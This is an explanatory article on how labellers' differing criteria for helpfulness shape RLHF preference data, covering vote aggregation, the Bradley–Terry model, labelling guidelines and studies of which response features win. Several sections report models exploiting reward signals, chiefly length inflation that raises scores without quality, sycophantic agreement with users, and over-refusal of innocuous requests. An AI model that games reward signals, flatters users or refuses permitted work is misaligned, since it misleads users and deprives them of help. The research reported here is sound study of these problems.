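# How labellers' different criteria for helpfulness shape preference data for language models

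## What does a preference label record, and how is it used in training?

Developers train chatbots partly on human choices between responses. A person, called a labeller, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Labellers may be paid workers, experts or ordinary users voting inside an app. The record of which response was picked is a preference label, and developers use many thousands of these labels to train the chatbot to give responses that people prefer. Labellers usually aim to pick the more helpful response, but they can judge helpfulness by many criteria, such as correctness, brevity, thoroughness, format or tone, and the label does not record which criterion decided the choice.

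MultiPref is a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, each judged by four of roughly 200 paid labellers. One prompt in it asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One response is 356 words long and gives a numbered list of factors to consider, starting with style. The other is 53 words long and begins by saying that it depends on personal preference. The four labellers disagreed on this pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual votes and uses this pair to illustrate disagreement over verbosity.

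Both choices are easy to defend. Someone buying for a relative whose taste they don't know might want the checklist, while someone who asked in passing would rather not read 356 words about a necklace. But a vote for either response enters the training data only as a record of which one won. The researchers supplied the word "verbosity" themselves after reading the pair. The responses also differ in layout and in how much advice they give, so a vote for the long one could equally reflect any of these differences. MultiPref holds separate judgements on particular aspects of the responses, but the overall choice is recorded without a reason.

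### From a choice to a trained chatbot

The standard way to train a language model on preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nathan Lambert, who has trained many open models at the Allen Institute for AI, describes it in his *RLHF Book* (2026). OpenAI used the classic version in 2022 to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

Collecting a preference label starts with a language model that the developer has already trained on example answers so that it can answer questions. The developer gives this model a prompt and has it generate two or more responses. A labeller sees them side by side and chooses one. Many interfaces collect more than the choice. MultiPref's labellers could declare a tie, and they marked whether the winner was significantly or slightly better. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties because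 it has no midpoint. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that Anthropic still reduced these grades to a binary signal before training on them, as other developers did.

If several labellers judged the same pair, the developer also has to combine their votes, usually by majority. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes one method for MultiPref, in which a tie counts as half a vote for each side and the response with more than half the total becomes the "chosen" one. Suppose two labellers had picked the long necklace answer, one the short answer, and one had called it a tie. The long answer would get 2.5 of the 4 votes, or 62.5%, and the dataset would list it as chosen and the short one as rejected. This method keeps the percentage as a "soft label" next to the pair, while a plain majority vote discards it. Lambert points out that "chosen"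 only means better than the alternative on the screen, so both responses may be wrong.

Next, the developer trains a reward model on these pairs. The reward model is typically a copy of the question-answering model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until chosen responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones.

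The last stage needs no labeller. The chatbot generates responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity it tries to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the chatbot's response and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. Whatever mixture of criteria went into the labels influences the chatbot through this score. The symbol π stands for the chatbot in training, which assigns a probability to every possible response, and π_ref for the same chatbot before this stage began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Developers include the penalty because the score only approximates what people want, and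 a chatbot trained solely to maximise it can drift into responses that score well but aren't good. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 in this last stage.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into scores, the developer needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

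P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

P(A beats B) is the probability that a labeller chooses response A over response B, and r_A and r_B are the scores the reward model gives the two responses to the same prompt. The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A scores 1 point higher, and 88% when A scores 2 points higher. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

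Training then minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. For one label it is

L = −ln σ(r_c − r_r)

where r_c is the score of the chosen response, r_r is the score of the rejected one and ln is the natural logarithm. If the reward model puts the chosen response 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13. If it puts the chosen response 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13. The developer averages this over the whole dataset and adjusts the reward model to bring the average down.

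Now suppose that 70% of labellers choose the long necklace answer. Call it A, and write d for the gap r_A − r_B. The average loss on this pair is

−0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln(1 − σ(d))

Its slope with respect to d works out to σ(d) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.7, which means d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A wider gap would fit the majority's votes better, but it would cost more on the other 30%. (This needs all the votes, or at least the 70% figure, to survive into training. If a majority vote has already reduced the pair to "A won", only the first kind of loss is left, and that keeps falling as d grows. Nothing in the pair itself then holds the gap at 0.85.)

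We can learn very little about the labellers from a gap of 0.85. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines a population's preference as the mean of its labellers' probabilities of choosing A. That mean is the same whether 70% of labellers always choose the long answer and the rest never do, or every labeller chooses it 70% of the time, so the fitted gap is also the same.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that anonymous either/or votes cannot separate these cases, however many votes there are. They also added another possibility, that some labellers have no preference and pick at random because the form makes them pick. Their formulas give these figures for the necklace pair:

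| Who is voting | Votes for the long answer | Same person, asked twice, gives two different answers | Would declare a tie if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% always want the long answer, 30% always want the short one | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone picks the long answer 70% of the time | 70% | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always want the long answer, 60% have no preference and pick at random | 70% | 30% | 60% |

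In all of these populations, two different labellers disagree 42% of the time, so comparing labellers with each other doesn't distinguish the populations either. Asking the same labeller again helps, as does adding a tie button, but each answers only part of the question. The distinction matters because a stable split between labellers is a reason to give different users different answers, while random variation is a reason to average the votes. Saravanan and colleagues' theory establishes what can't be inferred from the votes, but they tested it only on synthetic data, so we don't know which row real labellers resemble.

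### Three ways in which criteria merge

A single labeller may have several criteria that conflict. They may like the detail of the long necklace answer and dislike its length, but the label records only which answer they chose. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, stress that a binary choice shows which answer a labeller preferred but not how strongly, so a labeller who very nearly chose the short answer leaves the same label as one who never considered it. A labeller who shifts between criteria can also have circular preferences. They might prefer the 356-word answer to the 53-word one for its detail, the 53-word one to a curt 20-word reply for its tone, and the 20-word reply to the 356-word answer because it is quick to read. No three scores can reproduce these preferences, because the 356-word answer would have to score both higher and lower than the 20-word reply.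 *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among the ways real preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model, and traces them to different attributes deciding different comparisons.

Criteria can also differ between labellers, with one person consistently preferring thoroughness and another brevity. The reward model receives the prompt and the response but usually nothing about who voted, so it must give the long necklace answer one score for both of them. Researchers use the term "hidden context" for anything that affected the label but is missing from the data, such as the labeller's identity or the criterion they applied. Under the usual reading of the Bradley–Terry model, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) spells out, every response has one fixed true value for a given prompt, and the randomness in the labels comes from the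 biases of individual labellers. This reading treats the person who wants 53 words as a source of noise around a value that everyone shares, which is a strong assumption to make about a necklace answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also cites a proof that comparisons of two responses cannot recover the mix of labeller types behind them, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three. The repeat votes in the table above measure how much stable disagreement there is but do not identify the groups.

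The criteria also change with the prompt. Among the examples that Zhang and colleagues collected, one user wants a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", and the choice between two poems is largely a matter of taste. Another tells the chatbot to pretend to be a server running PostgreSQL, a database program. One response describes the server's virtues and the other produces a command prompt, so the vote depends on what the labeller thinks the user meant. A third prompt asks for an algorithm from number theory, and an error in one response may decide the vote if the labeller notices it. This variation is the easiest for a reward model to handle, at least in principle, because the model receives the prompt as input and can learn that poems and algorithms call for different criteria. It still has to infer from the votes alone which difference between the responses mattered in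 each case.

A single dataset can contain all of this at once, along with plain mistakes, and a 70% vote looks the same whatever produced it.

### Where the method came from, and its place in 2026

Training systems on human feedback is older than chatbots. In 2008, TAMER learned from people who scored its actions as it worked. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons instead in 2017. People watched pairs of short clips of a program playing Atari games and said which was better, and the program learned from a reward model fitted to those choices. Researchers applied the method to language models from 2019, first on narrower tasks such as summarising. InstructGPT followed in 2022, and then ChatGPT, which OpenAI said it had trained by the same methods with slightly different data collection. Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, trains the chatbot directly on the chosen and rejected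 pairs without a separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

Human preference labels are now one of several training signals. A developer can also prompt a language model, known as an LLM judge, to compare responses, and train on its choices as if they were a person's. According to Lambert, it is not public how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI, and as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

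For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use programs to check answers and reward the correct ones, and this method has used a fast-growing share of computing power since late 2024. Automatic checks can also produce preference pairs. If the prompt asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", the developer can pair a poem that follows this rule with one that doesn't. The developer then knows the reason for the label, having built the pair around that rule.

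Preference training is still used for qualities that are hard to check. The RLHF Book describes its role as largely one of style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Even DeepSeek's R1, the model that made checkable rewards popular, used preference-based reward models again in its final training stage. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that even when an answer can be checked, a developer may want to reward style, consistency or length on top of correctness, and must decide by how much. For open-ended prompts, it describes a newer option, the rubric, which is a written list of criteria. An LLM judge applies the criteria one at a time, and a formula combines the results into a single score. No program can check whether gold or silver makes the better gift, so for that prompt the developer still depends on somebody's choice, or on a rubric and a judge to apply it.

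## What are labellers told to look for?

The developer usually gives labellers instructions before they choose between two responses. These range from a bare request to pick the better response to several pages of definitions, examples and rules for close calls.

### Loose instructions

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where anyone can compare two models, whose names stay hidden until the vote. The visitor writes a prompt, reads both responses and picks the better one, declares a tie or presses a button marked "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they ask visitors only to vote for the better response because it is difficult to set a consistent grading rubric across many people. They leave "better" undefined, but the visitor wrote the prompt, so nobody else has to guess what they wanted from it. Someone who asked about necklaces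 in passing, for example, can vote for the 53-word answer for that reason.

Anthropic's 2022 criteria for helpfulness look almost as open. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote that they did not aim to define "helpful" and mostly let labellers interpret it "as they see fit". Labellers chatted with a model about any text-based task they liked, and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. The researchers picked their regular labellers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and did not filter them by agreement with other people's choices.

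However, the appendix contains fuller instructions, which labellers could open from the task page and which cover helpfulness in some detail. They say the AI should help as a friend or an expert on the subject would. That might mean showing empathy if the user describes a difficult personal situation, but a practical request calls for a concise response. In one example, a user who has a cat and has just got a dog asks how to introduce them. A friendly reply that asks for a description of the pets counts as indirect, because the AI doesn't need the description to start helping. The instructions also ask labellers to fact-check specific claims and to be very suspicious of web links, since the model had no internet access and often invented them. The researchers discussed difficult cases with their regular labellers on Slack as they came up.

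Labellers didn't always follow this guidance. Bai and colleagues report that labellers often preferred responses with broken links, and that they hadn't expected labellers to do much fact-checking. So we can't infer the criteria labellers used from the instructions alone.

### Ranked criteria

OpenAI was more prescriptive with InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, which partly measured how closely their rankings of responses matched the researchers' own. The labellers judged responses by helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers had them prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but switched the priority to truthfulness and harmlessness for the final evaluations, since these were what they said they really cared about.

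They ranked the criteria differently in training and evaluation because putting harmlessness first in training would have required teaching the model to refuse some requests. Different applications carry different risks, and a model that learns to refuse may also start refusing innocuous requests, so they left the problem for later work. As a result, the reward model learned from one ranking, and people graded the finished chatbot by another. Suppose one response does everything the user asked but includes a false detail, and the other is accurate but less useful. The same labeller could correctly choose the first for the training data and the second in the evaluation, without changing their mind about either response.

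The published excerpt from the evaluation instructions includes an exception that lets labellers prefer a more helpful response even if it is slightly less truthful or harmless. The response must be much more helpful, and the task must not be a high-stakes one such as medical advice or a loan application. Labellers decide for themselves what counts as "much" and "slightly". In borderline cases, they should ask which response they would rather get from a customer assistant. The excerpt's examples of helpfulness include writing clearly, answering the question the user meant to ask and "not giving overly long or rambling answers".

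Labellers can't learn from such a list what a prompt's writer wanted. OpenAI's customers had written about four fifths of the prompts in the reward model's training data, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller who only reads a prompt may misjudge what its writer intended. Arena and Anthropic avoided this problem by having people judge responses to their own prompts. But this may teach models to flatter the person who asked, and Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether someone else should judge the responses to prevent that.

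InstructGPT's labelling instructions are still a popular public example. Developers now agree on instructions with commercial data suppliers, and Lambert describes these as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities.

### When the guideline picks the winner

A specific enough guideline can settle a comparison before anyone reads the responses. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of questions about images, with separate preference labels for helpfulness and safety. Under their guidelines, labellers score helpfulness from 0 to 3 and cannot give a high score to a brief or insufficiently detailed response. The guidelines also include an instruction not to let length influence the decision, and it is hard to see how labellers could follow both rules.

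Under these guidelines, the 53-word necklace answer could hardly beat the 356-word one, even if the user wanted a quick reply. A reward model trained on such labels would learn to favour long answers. Someone studying the dataset later might conclude that people like long answers, when the preference came from the guidelines.

In one published case, a user asks how to bypass the security measures in an image. One response briefly names some methods, such as phishing and malware, and the other lists good security practices. The list is judged more helpful, even though the helpfulness judgment is supposed to ignore safety. According to the accompanying explanation, the list does not directly address the question, but the other response is very brief and lacks detail.

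These guidelines were probably given to a model rather than to human labellers. They are addressed to an "impartial judge", and Ji and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4o matched human labellers. A developer who trains on the resulting labels still gets a preference for detail that no user expressed.

### Criteria without weights

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, tried to define the criteria and let labellers decide how to balance them. Labellers chose between pairs of long research reports written by AI systems, and the researchers later used these choices to train a model that writes rubrics. All 16 labellers had at least a master's degree. At least three of them judged each pair, and the guidelines suggested spending 10 to 15 minutes on it.

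The guidelines define four dimensions: alignment with what the user asked, usefulness, completeness and coherence. The researchers deliberately set no weights, because they wanted the choices to capture how people trade the dimensions off on different questions. The guidelines also tell labellers not to reward length, formatting or the number of citations for its own sake, and to count padding against a report. Labellers had to give the main reason for each choice in one to three sentences. The researchers used these reasons only to check quality, so the reward signal came from the choices alone.

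The guidelines give the dimensions no weights, but they limit labellers' freedom with a priority order to use as a tie-breaker when dimensions conflict, with alignment first, then usefulness, completeness and coherence. This order covers every trade-off, since labellers only need to make one when dimensions conflict. A labeller who applied it strictly would always choose the better-aligned report, however small its lead and however much it left out. The data can therefore reflect labellers' own trade-offs only where they relied on the holistic judgement that the guidelines also ask for.

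Labellers also had to match the researchers' choices on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs before they could start. Similar test pairs made up 5% of every later batch, and anyone who fell below 80% on them had to stop and retrain. Lv and colleagues say the practice round was meant to align how people understood the dimensions, not to enforce one taste. But the round tested overall choices, so a labeller who understood every dimension but weighed them differently could fail. The researchers had also removed reports with evident factual errors before labelling began. This made the remaining comparisons subtler, but we can learn little from the choices about how much accuracy matters to people.

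### Three roles for a labeller

Whether these checks are a mistake depends on the labellers' role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension role, labellers stand in for the system's designers and judge cases that the designers have no time to judge. Designers can overrule a label they think is wrong. In the evidence role, labellers help the designers learn a fact, such as whether a medication dose is right, or a community's views, such as whether it finds a word offensive. In the authority role, labellers act as a representative sample of the public and have some right to decide how the system behaves, so the designers have a reason to comply even when they disagree.

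| Role | Whom to recruit | Example of a suitable question | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Against the designers' own labels, or by agreement between labellers | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | By agreement between labellers | A single verdict is usually enough |
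| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Would most people find this offensive? | By neither method | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | By neither method | Needs a moral argument; majority rule is a starting point |

The long necklace answer won 70% of the labellers' votes. If the labellers are standing in for the designers, the other 30% have probably misjudged what the designers want, and the dataset can simply record that the long answer won. But the dataset should keep the 70% figure if the developer wants to know what users like, because the figure shows how widely the preference is shared.

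The roles also call for different amounts of instruction. Worked examples help labellers imitate the designers, but Coyne argues that such examples suppress the independence that the authority role depends on. When labellers provide evidence, the designers can clarify the question but shouldn't supply the answer. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 data in this category. He criticises the Slack discussions for mixing the researchers' judgement with the labellers', though he accepts that the discussions may have been necessary. InstructGPT is his main example of extension, since its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

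On this account, the research-report checks make sense if experts can be right or wrong about report quality, but they work against the project if its aim is to learn how people weigh the dimensions.

Coyne also argues that many instructions leave the labeller's role unclear. A labeller who must ensure that responses are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" doesn't know whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. Different labellers will choose differently, so the labels will reflect a mixture of standards, a problem he calls fragmentation. He suggests that this may partly explain why labellers so often disagree, which is plausible, but he doesn't test it.

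He mainly recommends splitting labelling into dimensions that can be judged separately, and choosing the labellers, instructions, checks and method of combining votes for each one. Helpfulness would need splitting too, for instance into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. People with relevant knowledge could judge correctness, while the company could decide what tone it wants and have labellers apply that standard. One way to record the results is with attribute ratings, which give each criterion a separate score.

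Labelling each dimension separately would cost more, and the developer would still have to decide how much each one counts. Coyne replies that a single overall label already contains a hidden weighting, and that developers can also ask whether the weighting should come from designers, evidence or the public. This is a fair defence of splitting the labels, but it doesn't settle what the weights should be.

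### Should developers leave the criteria open?

The best reason to leave the criteria open is that people can often recognise a good answer without being able to say what makes it good. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful for such intuitions, which are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. If a developer could write down how to weigh detail against brevity for every prompt, it would have little need to ask labellers. The argument is stronger for experts, because a doctor comparing two answers about a drug may notice an omission that the guideline writers would never have thought to list. A fixed set of weights could then make the doctor choose the worse answer.

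With open criteria, however, the developer can't be sure which criteria labellers applied, and labellers' standards can change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. On average, 17.1% of votes were "both are bad", and this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The same voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The rise remained after the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts.

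The choice between the two responses was steadier. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. This is reassuring for anyone training reward models on such choices, but less so for anyone training a system on whether people found a response acceptable. The criteria may still have changed, because voters could have come to care more about accuracy and less about tone while favouring the stronger model just as often.

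Agreement rates are weak evidence that detailed instructions work better. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their labellers only about 63% of the time, while InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but the two projects compared different people on different prompts and responses. A second group of OpenAI labellers, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77% of the time. Bai and colleagues also found that labellers who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so a low rate may partly reflect harder comparisons. Nor does high agreement guarantee useful data. If a developer instructed labellers to always choose the longer response, they would agree almost perfectly, but the developer would learn nothing about what users want.

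A company that prescribes the criteria is clearly responsible for them. Coyne warns that a company can instead present its labels as the independent judgement of experts or the public while keeping much of the control, which makes it look less responsible for the results than it is.

The case for letting labellers use their own judgement seems strongest for how much each criterion should count, and weakest for what the criteria mean. Guidelines can define "complete" or tell labellers to check facts without deciding how much completeness or accuracy matters for a given prompt. A rule against brief answers does decide this, and will be wrong for some users. It is less clear how much the wording of guidelines matters in practice, and Coyne calls for experiments on it. A simple experiment would give comparable groups of labellers the same pairs of responses under different guidelines and count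 how many of the preferred responses change.

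## Which features of a response predict that it wins?

Instructions don't reliably show which criteria labellers apply, so researchers also try to infer the criteria from labellers' choices. If the longer response wins 60% of the time across thousands of pairs, length, or something that tends to come with it, is probably influencing those choices.

To do this, a researcher first describes how the two responses in each pair differ, often by having a language model judge which of them is more polite, more concise and so on. For each feature, the pair gets +1 if response A has more of it, −1 if response B does, and 0 if they are level. A logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict the choices:

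P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₙφₙ)

Each φ is a recorded difference and each α is the weight of that feature. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the gap between the two scores written as a sum, with one term per feature. In the necklace pair, the 356-word answer gets +1 for length, +1 for structure and −1 for conciseness. If the weights were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, the sum would be 0.4 and the answer's predicted chance of winning would be 60%. With the same weights, a response that differed from its rival only in being longer would have a predicted chance of 57%.

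### Features chosen in advance

In the earliest of these studies, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) chose the features before looking at the votes. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's 2022 preference labels, and had GPT-4 compare the responses on 23 features, including truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's views. A regression on these comparisons correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. All else being equal, truthful responses did better, but so did responses that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative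 tone predicted more in some versions of the analysis.

A second experiment suggests that people sometimes prefer sycophantic replies because they can't tell the replies are wrong, rather than because they like flattery. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers a misconception with two replies, one that endorsed it persuasively and one that corrected it and explained why. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Endorsing the misconception didn't flatter them, since they hadn't voiced it themselves. They also weren't allowed to look anything up, so some of them probably couldn't tell which reply was right.

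A response may also agree with a user because the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether each claim by a user was valid and how far each response agreed with it. They compared HH-RLHF, Arena and Community Alignment, which was collected in five countries to study differences in values. The table gives the share of pairs in which the more agreeable response won minus the share in which it lost, in percentage points.

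| Claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, responses that agree with the user mostly lose their advantage when the user's moral claim is invalid, and in Community Alignment, responses that disagree win more often in such cases. The Arena result is worrying because voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user was wrong. These are raw counts that, unlike the 2023 regression, don't control for other features, so some responses that agreed may have won because they were better written. Still, the counts make it hard to argue that labellers in general reward flattery.

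The weights also depend on the kind of prompt. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) sampled about 5,200 Arena votes, divided them by type of request and fitted a separate regression for each type. GPT-4-Turbo rated the responses on most of the 29 properties. Rich information, length and good formatting helped most when users asked for advice, while novelty helped most in creative writing. When the user had expressed a subjective opinion, supporting that opinion helped most. In nearly every setting, voters disliked responses in which the model admitted its limits.

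Accuracy mattered less than one might hope. All else being equal, a response with fewer severe errors won 62.9% of the time. Having fewer moderate errors gave 52.5%, and having fewer minor errors gave 49.0%, which is no advantage at all. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the same pairs, the figure for severe errors was 76.2%. This comparison is tilted against people, however, because GPT-4-Turbo had also identified the errors. It is unsurprising that a model votes against errors it can detect, whereas a person may have missed them or disagreed that they were errors. (Four of the researchers checked the detected errors and agreed with about 85% of them.)

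In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested more directly whether people don't notice errors or don't mind them. One group of crowdworkers marked ten types of error in 900 texts, mostly written by language models. Another group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. In a regression of the ratings on the errors, refusing to answer lowered the rating the most. Factual errors also lowered it, but by much less.

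The researchers then varied the tone by giving the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. They checked 300 of the responses themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall and missed more of them in assertive responses. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the cautious responses contained fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues point out that this could also mean that good responses come across as assertive.

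The instructions changed more than the tone, since the cautious responses also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. But the experiment does show that a small weight on accuracy doesn't mean labellers don't care about it, because they may care a great deal and still vote for a response that is confident but wrong.

### Length

Longer responses win more often in many datasets. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) calculated how often the longer of two responses was preferred. The figure was 55.7% for WebGPT, where people chose between answers to questions, 59.6% for technical questions on Stack Exchange, where upvotes decided the winner, and 63.1% for a dataset in which a language model was prompted to write better and worse responses. Only the WebGPT figure comes from people hired to compare responses, and it is not much above the 50% expected by chance.

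Even so, this small imbalance had a large effect in training. The researchers trained a reward model on the WebGPT choices and used it to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. The average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The reward scores rose too, but only 2% of the rise remained when the researchers compared responses of similar length from before and after training. That share was 27% for the synthetic dataset and 53% for Stack Exchange.

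They also replaced the reward model with a formula that knew nothing about content:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The reward is highest for a response of exactly the target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. A model trained with this reward beat the untrained model in 56% of comparisons, and the model trained on human choices did so in 58%. Language models judged these comparisons and may be biased towards longer responses, so we can't conclude that people would have liked the two trained models equally.

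The reward model seems to have relied on length because it was the easiest feature to learn. Its predictions on most of the training pairs had low confidence, and its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On Stack Exchange it fell from 70% to 61.9%, so the reward model could still learn something besides length from that data.

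The reward models of 2023 were small, but recent studies of people's choices still find that length matters. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analysed the PRISM dataset and found that length had the strongest association with ratings, although the PRISM survey included no question about it. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, the winning answers were longer but no better on the safety-critical criteria.

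But longer responses usually differ from shorter ones in other ways too, as the necklace answers showed. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) included length, formatting and language in a single ranking model of about 137,000 votes from compar:IA, a French-language arena, and found that many of their associations with winning overlap. In a study that measures only length, some of its apparent effect will therefore come from headings and lists. Even an accurate estimate of length's effect wouldn't show whether voters were wrong to favour the longer response, because the extra words sometimes contain what the user needed.

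### Features found in the data

Researchers who list features in advance can test only the ones they thought of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find the features automatically and applied it to seven datasets.

First, an embedding model converts each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. The researchers subtract the numbers for response B from those for response A. The result represents how the responses differ, but a person couldn't interpret it. So they train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that compresses this difference into 32 numbers and then approximately reconstructs the difference from them. "Sparse" means that only about four of the 32 numbers can be nonzero for a typical pair. Because of this limit, each number has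 to represent a kind of difference that occurs in many pairs. It is positive if response A has more of the feature and negative if response B does. For the necklace pair, one nonzero number might reflect the use of a list and another the amount of practical advice.

The features have no names at this point, so GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". It does this five times with different pairs. A smaller model then applies each description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description that best matches the feature's actual values. They drop a feature if no description matches reliably. This left 22 of the 32 features in Arena and 31 in Community Alignment.

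Only in the last step do the votes come in. For each feature separately, the researchers fit

P(A beats B) = σ(a + b·z + c·ℓ)

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. Including ℓ prevents a feature from getting credit merely because it makes responses longer. The researchers then report how much the predicted win rate changes between pairs where A has the feature and pairs where B has it, at the same length. In Arena, the change for Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) was +19 percentage points. A response with more of it thus won roughly 60% of the time, and its rival 40%.

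The first two steps don't use the votes, and they show what a dataset can measure. If both responses in every pair were numbered lists, the votes couldn't show whether people like lists. Movva and colleagues call the features that vary between responses "measurable preferences" and the ones that predict the vote "expressed preferences".

The features that predict a win depend heavily on how the developer generates the responses. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone, style and whether they engaged with the topic at all. Community Alignment had one model write four responses reflecting diverse values. These were fairly uniform in style but differed in substance, such as whether they stressed social justice or recommended luxury. Two teams could therefore ask the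 same people the same questions and learn about different criteria. A developer can check how the responses differ before paying anyone to vote.

The study offers little evidence about correctness, an important criterion, because the researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. The results therefore mostly concern taste, tone and safety.

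The researchers used the AUC to measure how well the features explain the votes. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair that A won above a randomly chosen pair that B won, and guessing gives 0.5. The 32 features achieved 0.672 on average, against 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same votes. The researchers calculated that the features captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% in Arena but only 30% in HH-RLHF, so a few simple features account for Arena's votes far better than for the choices of Anthropic's labellers.

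The low figure for HH-RLHF is a little odd, because a regression on 23 hand-picked features nearly matched a reward model on that dataset in 2023. The two analyses used different parts of the dataset and different measures. It may also matter that GPT-4 was given both full responses in the earlier study and could judge, for example, which was more truthful. That is hard to recover from a difference between embeddings.

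Movva and colleagues also checked the features against written explanations that some Community Alignment labellers had given for their choices. About 60% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

### Conflicts between datasets

The effects below are changes in win rate at equal length, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Effect |
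|---|---|---|
| Arena | Uses Markdown formatting | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Answers directly with concrete, practical suggestions | +36 |
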